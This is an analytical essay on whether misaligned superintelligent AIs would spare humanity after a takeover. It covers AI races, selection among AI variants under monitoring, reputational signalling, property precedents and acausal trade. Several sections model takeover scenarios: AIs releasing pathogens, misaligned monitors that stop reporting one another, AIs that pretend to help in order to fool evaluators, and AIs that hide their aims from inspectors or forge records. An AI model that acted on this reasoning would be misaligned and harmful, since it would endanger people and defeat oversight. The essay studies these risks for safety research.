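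Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI whose goals could be fully satisfied would probably kill people. One solar system might be enough for it, but it would start with ours, and its first industry could make Earth uninhabitable. They compare this to people destroying chimpanzees' habitat for land and wood, even though many people care about chimpanzees.

This argument is persuasive for an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. But an AI that can be satisfied with limited resources loses less by waiting than one that wants every galaxy it can reach, so even slight care could lead it to move its industry off Earth before causing serious damage. People who clear a forest, by contrast, often depend on the land for their living, and sparing it can cost them much of their income.

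Developers might be able to make AIs easier to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI things it wants that are easy to provide, such as high scores on its tasks, for as long as nobody catches it undermining human control. If cooperation gives the AI 99 per cent of the value of its best outcome, and it is 90 per cent sure that developers will keep their word, it shouldn't attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above about 89 per cent.

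A superintelligence might well exceed that figure, and the essay acknowledges that the method eventually stops working as AIs become more powerful. The method could also backfire with an AI that has mixed motives. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the rest is a desire for long-term power, then once the first part is satisfied, the desire for power may determine what the AI does.

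### Institutions

Mohseni also answers the view that institutions will protect people whatever AIs want. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and $\alpha$ measures how much those people care about everyone else. In one of his examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI can produce 92 per cent of its output alone. The other 95 per cent need an $\alpha$ of 0.81 to stay above theirs when the AI can produce only half. The groups differ because he assumes that the majority bargain less effectively and lose more if talks fail.

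If the AI can get the same work from any of several groups of workers, they undercut one another until the group it chooses gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Workers could therefore earn almost nothing even if human labour as a whole were essential.

If AIs are independent parties, law might still protect people, but it would have to rely on penalties once trade no longer gives AIs a reason to respect the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. In Mohseni's model, a penalty counts towards $\gamma$, and he expects it to shrink relative to what the AI can produce.

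But growth also reduces the penalty that humans must be able to threaten. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans will accept a deal that keeps them at their baseline if $\gamma$, the share of its potential output they can threaten, is greater than $x_h$, the share of resources they need. If people need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to threaten more than a tenth of the AI's potential output. If growth reduces their need to a billionth, a threat to slightly more than a billionth makes such a deal possible. The AI could still use its bargaining power to insist on worse terms, or disable whatever lets humans carry out the threat.

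## Competition and selection among AIs

An AI could leave humans alone and lose almost nothing if it had no rivals. But rivals can exploit whatever time or resources it gives up, so sparing humans might mean losing much of what it hoped to win. AIs that give something to humans may also grow more slowly than AIs that don't, so care for humans could become rarer even if no AI changed its goals.

### Races between AIs

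In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano named conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. To beat a rival of similar strength, an AI may need to build industry as fast as it can or seize what humans have. The AIs would together lose almost nothing if they all slowed down by a few days, but if only one did, the others could take a much larger share.

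Suppose two equally strong AIs have industries that double every month, and they eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to the size of those industries. If one of them stops growing for a month to keep Earth habitable, it gets a third instead of a half, so it loses a third of what it would have won. A lone AI that waited a month would lose one part in 60 billion, so the race makes the loss 20 billion times larger. If the industries double every week, a 30-day wait leaves the AI that waits with about 5 per cent. Delay could lose an AI even more in a race to settle other galaxies, because if all probes travel at the same speed, those that leave a day earlier arrive first everywhere.

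Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, accepts that a tiny motive to spare humans could fail in such a race, but he thinks a motive strong enough for an AI to give up more than a thousandth of its resources would probably suffice. That seems too optimistic for a race this close, where sparing humans takes a third of an AI's resources.

Even without a race, a single AI that wants to expand quickly could ruin Earth. Greenblatt points out that such an AI will expand quickly unless the others fight it or make a deal with it. If each of ten AIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of being willing to hold back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35 per cent. A single AI could, however, provide shelters or uploads. If each of the ten independently had a 10 per cent chance of caring enough to do this, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did. That AI would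 still have to rescue people before the others' industry killed them, and then defend the shelter. AIs built from the same model would probably make similar choices, which would bring the two probabilities closer to 90 and 10 per cent, the figures for a single AI.

The number of rogue AIs also matters during the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks that if there are many, it is more likely that at least one would gain from causing mass deaths, for example by releasing a pandemic. An AI could kill a great many people this way and still fail to take over.

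### Whether the AIs would fight or settle

Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead more easily than Christiano believes. Another commenter in the thread expected AI to go from automating all AI research to nearing the limits of its hardware in about six months, but still thought it quite plausible, though no more than 80 per cent likely, that several groups would be competing. If one AI did win quickly, humans would avoid a long competition among AIs, but they would depend entirely on the winner's goals.

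Several AIs might also make peace. A commenter argued that unless their goals are directly opposed, AIs can agree to divide the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations. European colonial powers often fought one another and still conquered most of the world, so conflict among AIs might not protect humans either. Someone else objected that coordination is hard for anybody, and that it's unclear why AIs would find it easier with one another than with humans. An AI that expects to outgrow its rivals faces the same commitment problem with them as with humans.

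If AIs could enforce a settlement among themselves, a little care for humans would matter again. Suppose ten AIs hold equal shares and only one cares about people. It could compensate the other nine for waiting a month. The total loss from waiting is one part in 60 billion of everything, so the caring AI would have to give up about one part in 6 billion of its own share. A settlement could therefore save humans, but only if at least one of the AIs in it wanted that.

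Rivalry among AIs could give people somewhere to flee and also raise the price of human work. Mohseni shows that AIs competing for human partners would bid up the human share until people received everything their cooperation adds. Once AIs can produce everything without humans, they bid nothing, however many AIs there are. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, might not bid against each other.

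### When misaligned AIs spread

People copy, modify and retire AI systems, and AIs may come to do this themselves. Mohseni asks which variants become common if each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Aligned variants leave humans a share $x_a$ and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. On average it then keeps $1-\sigma q$, while an aligned variant keeps $1-x_a$. Misaligned variants spread if

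$$\sigma q < x_a.$$

The expected sanction has to be at least as large as the share that aligned variants give away. A sanction here means any loss, including a developer retiring the system or customers leaving it.

AIs may themselves be the monitors. If misaligned monitors report nothing, detection falls as they become common. Let $z$ be the misaligned fraction of the population and $q_0$ the detection rate when every monitor is aligned, so that $q = q_0(1-z)$. There is then a tipping point at

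$$z^\dagger = 1 - \frac{x_a}{\sigma q_0}.$$

Suppose aligned variants leave humans a tenth of their resources, a detected variant loses half its resources, and $q_0$ is 0.8. The tipping point is then a misaligned share of $1 - 0.1/0.4$, or 75 per cent. When half the population is misaligned, the probability of detection is 0.4 and the expected sanction is 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned share shrinks. At 80 per cent misaligned, the expected sanction is 0.08, and misaligned variants take over the population.

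The tipping point falls if AIs get better at hiding. With $q_0$ at 0.25 instead of 0.8, misaligned variants need to reach only 20 per cent of the population to pass it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

He also adds selection to his example of a transition in which humans need a third of all resources. Capability rises from 1 to 1,000, and at the start, four-fifths of the AIs have an alignment of at least 0.99. If the mix of variants never changes, average human welfare falls below its pre-AI level when capability reaches about 180. With slow selection, this happens at about 110, and with fast selection, at about 7.

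A third is a large share to give away, though. If humans need only a billionth, an expected sanction of slightly more than a billionth is enough. With the penalty and detection rate of the first example, misaligned variants could take over only if they already made up all but 2.5 billionths of the population. Even with no sanctions, their numbers would take about 700 million growth periods to double relative to the aligned variants, compared with about seven when the share given away is a tenth.

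But $x_a$ is a share of the AIs' resources at the time. While most of their industry is still on Earth, keeping the planet habitable could take much more than a billionth of those resources. Selection against caring about humans is therefore strongest in the early years, when a race would also be most dangerous.

Lo and Zhao find that heavier penalties can backfire when evaluators make mistakes, although Mohseni's condition suggests that heavier penalties are always better. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping humans reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Honest helpers grow fastest only if the penalty for AIs judged unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 per cent of their growth. Below that range, openly selfish AIs grow faster. At a penalty of 90 per cent, pretenders grow faster, keeping 85 per cent of their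 growth, while helpers keep 82 per cent on average because evaluators wrongly punish some of them.

Selection can change how much AIs care about humans only if variants differ in that care and pass the difference on. A superintelligence would have reason to keep its goals unchanged, as Bostrom argued, so it might check every copy for drift. Copies would then vary little, so selection would have little effect and the AI population would keep whatever degree of care it started with.

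### Why caring AIs may leave the giving to others

Several AIs that all care about humans can still give them too little, because care for humans is a public good. If one AI looks after people, every other AI that wants them to do well benefits even if it contributes nothing. Mohseni proves that in equilibrium an AI gives to humans only if every AI that cares more about them has given all it has.

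In an example using his formulas, two AIs each control half of all output. Capability is 1 and human productivity is 10, so people need a tenth of total output to be as well off as before AI. One AI has an alignment of 0.5 and the other 0.1. The more caring AI wants humans to have about 23 per cent of the total, and gives them this from its own half. The other would give about 1 per cent if it were alone, but gives nothing because humans already receive more than that. It keeps 50 per cent of total output to reinvest, while the caring AI keeps 27 per cent.

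The caring AI's share of output therefore shrinks. Eventually it can't provide 23 per cent, so it gives away everything it produces and stops growing. Humans end up with about 1 per cent, which is what the less caring AI would have given them on its own. So Mohseni rejects the idea that one well-aligned AI would be enough, and says that every AI with substantial resources has to meet the same requirement that a single AI would. If they all have the same alignment, there is an equilibrium in which each gives the same fraction and the human share stays constant.

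His standard is again welfare at the pre-AI level. In a large enough economy, 1 per cent would keep everyone alive. The AIs in this model also do not plan ahead. An AI that did might give people only what they needed to survive, reinvest the rest until its rivals were no longer a threat, and be generous afterwards. It could also press the other AIs to sign an agreement that all of them would contribute.

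### Helping humans as insurance

Selection can favour AIs that help humans if humans decide which AIs recover from disasters. Lo and Zhao model lineages, groups of AI copies that share a policy and much of their infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a helpful copy uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed copy uses everything to make more copies. With probability $p$, a disaster such as a flaw in the shared weights or a loss of power hits the whole lineage at once. Copies then survive only if humans restore them or the lineage restores itself. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability $a$ and a self-directed copy with probability $1-a$, so $a$ measures how accurately they target their help.

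A lineage that never helps humans grows fastest until the first disaster, which wipes it out if humans restore only helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself. A lineage in which every copy helps recovers better but grows more slowly the rest of the time. Because growth compounds, one total loss outweighs any number of good cycles, and the lineage that does best in the long run may be one in which some copies help humans, as insurance against disaster, and the rest don't. If disaster strikes in one cycle out of 20 and helping reduces a copy's growth by a tenth, the most successful lineage has half its copies helping.

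Selection favours helpful AIs only if humans reward the particular copies that helped. General gratitude isn't enough, because if helpful AIs make humanity richer and humanity then supports AIs of every kind, selfish lineages benefit just as much without giving up anything to help.

Let $h$ be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, divided by humans' capacity to restore it. For $a$ above one half, the most successful share of helpful copies is

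$$f = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-a+h)}{2a-1},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second grows when humans restore selfish copies by mistake, which gives those copies protection without the premium, and when the lineage can restore itself, which gives it another kind of insurance. The table applies the formula to a disaster in one cycle out of 50 and a cost of a tenth.

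| Accuracy of human targeting ($a$) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | At 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% help | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | None |
| 90% | 8% | None | None |
| 85% | None | None | None |

In the model, the lineage's copies stop helping humans once humans' targeting accuracy falls to about 86 per cent, even if the lineage can't restore itself at all. If humans never make a mistake, the copies still stop helping once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20 per cent of human capacity. AIs could therefore abandon humans long before they could manage entirely without them.

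Lineages can cross the second threshold by investing in their own repairs. Lo and Zhao show that when this investment protects a lineage better than helping humans does, the share of helpful copies drops suddenly to zero. Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of copies and the total rises tenfold, human help per copy falls by 90 per cent and $h$ rises from, say, 3 per cent to 30 per cent.

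The thresholds are much stricter if all the copies in a lineage act alike, as copies of one model might. In that case, either every copy helps or none does. With the same disaster rate and cost, every copy helps only if targeting is at least 99.4 per cent accurate or, under perfect targeting, if self-restoration is below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity.

Humans may also stop reserving their help for AIs that behaved well. Checking how each AI behaved takes effort, and people who don't check still get most of the benefits. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, in which careful and careless people pass on their habits. In the model, the careful type dies out when everyone shares the benefits equally. That process would take many generations, and a government could fund the checking through taxes, but competing companies could neglect the checking much sooner.

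Rewards between disasters would work better than restoration alone. Humans could give a bonus of extra resources to AIs they judge helpful. If a helpful copy's expected bonus exceeds a selfish copy's by at least the resources that helping uses, every copy in the most successful lineage helps, however rare disasters are. If helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources and humans judge copies correctly 95 per cent of the time, a bonus of about 11 per cent is enough.

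### When some help is too little

The most successful share of helpful copies depends on disasters, costs and how humans respond, not on how much help people need. In Lo and Zhao's model, if AIs' influence on the human population can grow without limit, human survival eventually depends on the balance between the good that helpful copies do and the harm that selfish ones do. If a selfish copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, at least a third of the copies must help for humans to survive. The best case in the table is 20 per cent, so the human population would fall towards zero, provided the AIs could keep growing fast enough without human restoration.

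Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for disasters, costs, accuracy and human needs, assuming that AIs couldn't restore themselves. Some help persisted in 7.9 per cent of the combinations, but there was enough to meet human needs in only 2.4 per cent. That share rose to 36 per cent when they added a bonus worth a fifth of an AI's normal yield. They chose the ranges of values for illustration, so the percentages aren't probabilities. They also assumed the effects on human population instead of deriving them from how people would live.

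Its time scale is also long. In three simulations of what happens after humans stop controlling which AIs can replicate, the AI population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle near its long-run share of helpful copies. One population began with a large majority of helpful copies and ended with 20 per cent. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that AIs that can plan might change their behaviour much faster.

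The outcome can also depend on luck. In another set of simulations, a larger human population can restore more AIs, which makes helping humans more valuable to the AIs and lets the population grow further. A shrinking population makes helping less valuable, so it shrinks further. All 1,000 runs started from identical conditions, and humans secured enough help within ten generations in 52 per cent of them. The AIs suffered five disasters during the first human generation in one run where humans succeeded, but only one in a run where humans died away. In the second run, the AIs multiplied before there were enough people to make helping worthwhile.

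## Sparing humans as a signal to other powerful agents

Other AIs can make it harder for an AI to spare humans, but they might also give it a reason to. If it has to work with them, it needs their trust, and they can see how it treats people who can no longer defend themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes this argument in *Eigenism* (2026). He expects AIs to share infrastructure and hand complex tasks to one another. An AI that disposed of humans as soon as they were weak would show the others that it keeps its commitments only while the balance of power suits it. They would have reason to worry, because newer models will eventually overtake each of them.

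Hendrycks concedes that reputation alone is rarely enough to prevent betrayal, and he gives the argument a single paragraph. The rest of the literature consists mostly of blog posts and podcast interviews, with no formal model or experiment.

### What sparing humans would prove

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why people can rely on some signals and not others. In his example, employers can't see how able a job applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If a degree costs an able person less than the extra pay it brings, and costs a less able person more, then only able people will get one. Employers can then trust the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. More generally, if an agent gains $B$ when others trust it, an act separates reliable agents from unreliable ones only if

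$$c_R < B < c_U,$$

where $c_R$ and $c_U$ are what the act costs a reliable and an unreliable agent.

Once an AI is secure, sparing humans doesn't show that it keeps its promises. If sparing them delayed its expansion by a month, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach, whether or not it is reliable. If being trusted is worth more than that, unreliable AIs will spare humans too.

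*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, a blog post with the most detailed case for sparing humans as a signal, acknowledges this problem. It compares the AI to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny part of a fortune to look good, and suggests that an AI could prove more by being much more generous. But a larger gift helps only if an unreliable AI would find it harder to make, and an AI that gives humans a tenth of its resources loses the same share whether or not it is reliable.

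Restraint during a takeover would be better evidence of an AI's reliability than sparing the survivors afterward. In the earlier example of a pathogen that kills most people, holding back lowers an AI's chance of winning by 0.05. An AI that dislikes breaking its word to humans might consider the betrayal as bad as a 0.03 drop in that chance, so holding back leaves it only 0.02 worse off. If the trust of other AIs is worth 0.03, this AI holds back and an unreliable one releases the pathogen. After winning, either AI would spare the survivors for the same 0.03, so sparing them wouldn't show whether it was reliable. The drawback of the earlier test is that an unreliable AI reveals itself by killing most people.

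### What killing humans would prove

Even when sparing humans is too easy to prove much, killing them can be revealing. Suppose other agents think an AI is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. They expect reliable AIs to spare humans 99 per cent of the time and unreliable AIs to do so 90 per cent of the time. If the AI spares humans, the probability that it is reliable becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.99}{0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.90} \approx 0.52.$$

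If the AI kills humans, the same calculation with 0.01 and 0.10 gives 0.09. So sparing humans adds almost nothing to the AI's reputation, but killing them removes most of it.

That loss could easily outweigh what a secure AI would gain by killing humans. Suppose full trust is worth a thousandth of everything the AI could otherwise have, and partial trust is worth proportionately less. The AI would then lose about 26 million times as much from the drop from 0.52 to 0.09 as from a month's delay, so even a one-in-a-million chance of discovery should be enough to stop it. But an AI that could use the pathogen to raise its chance of victory by 0.05 would hold back for this reason only if full trust were worth more than about 12 per cent of everything it could otherwise have.

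The result also depends on what observers expect of AIs in general. The table keeps the even starting odds.

| Reliable AIs that spare humans | Unreliable AIs that spare humans | Chance an AI is reliable if it spares them | Chance if it kills them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 90% | 99% | 48% | 91% |

If unreliable AIs spare humans as often as reliable ones do, observers can't judge an AI's reliability by whether it kills humans, and AIs no longer have a reputational reason to spare them. Some unreliable AIs might then start killing humans again, which would make killing a sign of unreliability once more. If nearly all AIs kill their makers, the rare AI that doesn't will stand out as trustworthy.

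In the last row, reliable AIs are more likely than unreliable ones to kill humans, perhaps because careful agents remove threats. An AI would then improve its reputation by killing humans. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* raises the related possibility that an AI might see destroying humans as good evidence that it is the ruthless, efficient kind of agent that survives.

### Who would be watching

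If one AI wins quickly, no other AI on Earth will be left to judge it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* therefore relies on aliens. It draws on the "grabby aliens" model by Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which expanding civilisations are rare, and young enough that their light hasn't reached us. An AI from Earth might meet one within hundreds of millions of years. The argument doesn't require aliens to exist, only that the AI can't rule them out. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, speculates that old civilisations and superintelligent AIs form groups that share information. If so, an AI that earned a bad reputation with one member of a group would have it with the others too.

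An AI has to be extremely patient to care about such a meeting. An AI that halves the value of a payoff for every 58,000 years of waiting would halve the value of one 100 million years away more than 1,700 times.

The aliens would also need to find out how the AI had treated humans. A friend of the blogger asked what would happen if the AI had altered people's brains to make them smile for the cameras. An AI could also kill everyone, keep their DNA and brain scans, and recreate a population when visitors approached. The post has no strong answer to faked evidence. It suggests that an AI that had really looked after its makers would invite inspectors and build lasting records, but an AI that hadn't could forge those records.

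An honest AI also might not have to treat people well. If observers ask only whether its creators still exist, a few thousand people in a shelter would satisfy them.

### Whether other agents could inspect the AI instead

Agents that can examine an AI's mind have less need to judge it by its past behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, and suggest that AIs might check one another's honesty directly, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them.

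Suppose an inspection for reliability is 99 per cent accurate. On the first set of numbers above, an AI that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being reliable if it killed humans and a 99 per cent chance if it spared them. The inspection therefore shrinks the reputational penalty for killing from 43 percentage points to 8.

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* replies that an AI takes a risk by letting a stranger examine it, because the stranger could learn its abilities and weaknesses. A more advanced AI could also show others a mind that looks trustworthy while hiding its real aims. Guive Assadi adds in *The case for AI property rights* that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. A jointly built AI might also contain a back door that the weaker party lacked the skill to find.

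These replies are most convincing for aliens, who would also have the most trouble checking whether humans were alive and well. AIs on Earth could see how humans were doing, but they would also be more likely than aliens to learn to inspect one another. Reputation would probably matter most in the early years, when several powerful AIs worked together but couldn't yet do this. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) asked why AIs would need contracts if reputation could keep them honest. Salib answered that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and less well between strangers. A few AI systems sharing one economy would fit that description much better than two civilisations meeting for the first time.

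### Whether treatment of the weak predicts treatment of equals

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that other AIs would learn much from how an AI treats humans. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he is a thief. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could ignore human property rights and respect those of other AIs without contradiction.

The analogy is weaker if the AI has made promises to humans, since the farmer never promised the hen anything. The contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose would put an AI's commitments to humans on public record, so other AIs could see whether it still kept them once humans couldn't enforce them in court. Hendrycks also has an answer that doesn't require AIs to see humans as equals. He argues that an AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to care how a potential partner treats the obsolete, because it will need to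 be treated well itself.

Research on states gives only indirect evidence. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that leaders' records of keeping or breaking alliance commitments affected whether they formed new alliances. But Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005), a study of crises in the 1930s and the Cold War, concluded that leaders judged an opponent's threats by its current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Both studies concern how states treat other states that matter to them. Neither tests whether a state that destroys a weak people loses the trust of strong ones.

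Assadi gives a closer historical case. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi says this made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously and made later wars with them worse, though he cites no study. But if he is right, it was other weak peoples, who might be next, that learned to distrust the United States. Britain still signed a treaty with the United States over the Canadian border in 1842, four years after American soldiers began forcing the Cherokees from their homes.

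That suggests an AI that killed humans might keep the trust of its equals but lose the trust of weaker AIs. Losing their trust would still matter if the AI depended on their work.

### The precedent of seizing human property

Hanson's case for living under the AIs' laws depends on AIs fearing the precedent that stealing from humans would set. He explained this fear in a 1994 essay about uploads, which he later quoted in the blog post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He writes that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be killed next week. Most societies contain many groups that the rest could destroy. The rest hold back partly because one successful attack would make the next easier to organise, and any of them could be its target.

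Suppose humans own a share $h$ of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI that joins in multiplies its wealth by $1/(1-h)$. But it now faces an added probability $r$ that other AIs will later take everything it owns. On average it ends up with $(1-r)/(1-h)$ times its original wealth, so it gains only if

$$r < h.$$

If humans own 90 per cent of everything, an AI gains by joining in a seizure of their property unless doing so makes its own ruin at least 90 per cent likely. If they own 0.01 per cent, an added risk of one in 10,000 is enough to deter it. The risk of setting a precedent therefore protects people best once they own very little compared with AIs, and would do little for them in the early years, when they still own most of the land and factories.

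Daniel Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that AIs could take property only from owners who produce nothing. AIs that still did useful work would then have no reason to fear losing their own. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs would one day be useless too but would still own their savings, so a rule that useless owners lose everything would threaten them as much as it threatened humans.

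This reply assumes that better AIs will keep replacing older ones. An AI that could upgrade itself indefinitely would have less to fear. When Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded as well, Filan answered that AIs are probably easier to improve, because engineers can record how they were trained and examine every artificial neuron. Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire on their savings, although he didn't want his argument to depend on it.

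A more serious weakness is that AIs could treat humans as a special case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a blog post that develops Hanson's argument, explains how a clear boundary would help them do so. If the line separating the victims from everybody else is more obvious than any other, robbing them makes later robberies only slightly more likely, so $r$ in the formula is small. The line also makes the first robbery easier to organise. Normally, anyone who proposes one has to win over most of the powerful before somebody reports the plot, but if everyone recognises the line, each AI can guess which side the others will take.

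The line between humans and machines is about as clear as a line could be. The post therefore expresses hope for many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under the same laws. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* similarly recommends that humans and robots live among each other and share institutions, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups.

It is hard to measure how much precedent restrains people today. Hanson observes that societies don't kill retirees, even though retirees no longer produce anything. But most people also care about the old, so *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* proposes looking at groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities. It offers a guess, not based on in-depth research, that even these groups fare better than they would without law.

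Assadi's main evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war contributed to that collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from nearly everyone, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when a society robs one group and leaves the rest alone.

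Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to act alone, or if AIs learn to coordinate almost perfectly. He puts the chance of a rapid feedback loop of AI self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent. Such a loop is the usual reason for expecting one AI to become far more powerful than the others. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict whether several AIs will share power.

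### An AI that only suspects it is being watched

An AI might also spare humans because it can't be sure that nobody is watching. Hendrycks argues that it should behave well whether or not it lives in a simulation. If it does, someone may be testing it now, and if it doesn't, later generations will use records of its actions to decide how to treat it. The second reason assumes that someone will eventually have power over the AI, so it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that expected to stay in control for ever.

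Observers might also prefer ruthlessness to mercy. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* considers simulators who select the most ruthless agents. If the AI thinks such simulators are as likely as ones who reward restraint, and that the rewards are equally large, the two incentives cancel out.

Some writers have tried to give a future AI reasons to spare humans. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes a broadcast asking aliens to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well. Even if no alien received it, the text would enter AIs' training data and might lead a superintelligence to take the possibility of aliens more seriously. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and lists reasons why exterminating humanity would not be in its interest. But a superintelligence would know why people had written these messages, and could judge for itself how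 likely aliens were to exist.

Uncertainty about who is watching might still help humans, because an AI that spares them can change its mind later, whereas killing them is irreversible unless the AI has kept what it needs to recreate them. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that an uncertain AI should therefore wait. This would protect people only until the AI became confident that nobody was watching or that any observers didn't care.

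## Payment from aliens, other worlds or simulators

An AI that needs nothing from humans and has no reputation to protect might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions several parties that might make such an offer. The AI might meet aliens who want humans alive. Humans in other branches of the universe might have aligned their AI and be willing to help. Distant agents might make decisions correlated with the AI's own, or someone might be running its world as a simulation.

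Aliens could reward the AI directly by giving it resources when they meet. Most of the other arrangements are forms of acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do in return.

### Why somebody has to pay

In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects you to take that box and leave another that holds $1,000. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, you should take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the first box or left it empty. Under logical decision theory, you should leave the $1,000, because your choice and the prediction result from the same reasoning, so an agent that would leave the $1,000 gets the $1 million. Two agents that reason this way can also cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Some people have inferred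 that a paperclip maximiser of this type would leave humanity a few stars.

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that an AI would not spare humans just because its decision theory lets it cooperate with other agents. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes only one box and leaves the $1,000 in the other, because doing so makes it richer. If the contents of the boxes no longer depend on its choice, it takes both. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser cooperates with another agent only when it gets more paperclips by doing so. Humans who have lost control have no paperclips to offer, so somebody else must have resources and want to use them on our behalf.

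Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replies that humans in worlds where they kept control could pay the AI. He agrees with Soares that nobody can buy half a universe for less than half a universe, or pay an AI with resources it would first have to hand over. But he proposes asking for only one planet and offering more than one in return, with the payment coming from those other worlds.

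### Aliens who might buy humans

Even a small chance of meeting aliens who would pay for living humans could give an AI reason to spare humans. Suppose the AI puts that chance at 1 per cent, and sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources. It can expect to gain if the aliens would pay more than a ten-millionth of what it owns. Aliens who controlled a similar volume of space could easily afford that.

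But the AI could sell buyers scans of people instead. Greenblatt's figure for uploads is a trillionth, so a payment of one ten-billionth would be enough at the same odds. If buyers pay as much for scans as for living people, the AI does best by scanning everyone, killing them and storing the files. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, Soares treats such a sale as more likely than any rescue by other humans, but he thinks it's still fair to say that the AI kills us all.

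What happened to the scans would depend on who bought them. Some aliens might give the copies a pleasant life, while others might want human minds for their own purposes. The AI could also sell the same file many times, so a kind buyer couldn't stop worse buyers from getting copies.

Aliens could pay only if the AI left people alive and free, but they would need genuine evidence that it had done so. They would also have to care about humans in particular. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research doubts that many would. Kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion contented beings somewhere else, in which case they would have no reason to pay for human survival.

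### The price of rescue from other branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches that can't communicate. Humans may align their AI in some branches and lose control of it in others. The humans who succeed could work out what a misaligned AI in another branch would want and whether it would spare its makers. If it would, they could devote part of their own universe to its goals. An AI that has just taken over could predict that such people exist and spare the humans in its own branch so that its goals are pursued in theirs.

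Let $p$ be the fraction of branches in which humans keep control, counting each branch by its weight in quantum mechanics. If sparing humans takes a billionth of a universe, the AIs break even when each successful world pays

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times 10^{-9}$$

of its own universe.

| Fraction of branches where humans keep control ($p$) | Share each successful world must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 billionth |
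| 1 in 10 | 9 billionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 millionth |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 thousandth |
| 1 in 1 billion | Nearly everything |

The worlds where humans succeeded in aligning AI would have to offer the misaligned AIs more than those AIs give up by sparing humans. The AIs must also value what happens in other branches. An AI that wants paperclips only in its own branch gets nothing in return for the billionth of its resources that it leaves to humans.

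A commenter under Matolcsi's essay describes the trade as a multiplier on humans' success. It moves resources from branches where humans won to branches where they lost, but doesn't give humans a larger share of the total across branches. Rescue in one branch therefore takes few resources only if humans solved alignment in a reasonable fraction of the others.

### How many branches succeed

Soares thinks $p$ could be far lower than people's estimates of success suggest. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may be unsure whether humans win in almost every branch or almost none. If winning required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, $p$ would be $2^{-75}$, or about one in $4\times10^{22}$. Ord thinks we could reach about that many stars, so successful worlds that gave away everything could pay for roughly one star per lost world. At a price of a billionth, 30 such coincidences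 would already be too many, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion.

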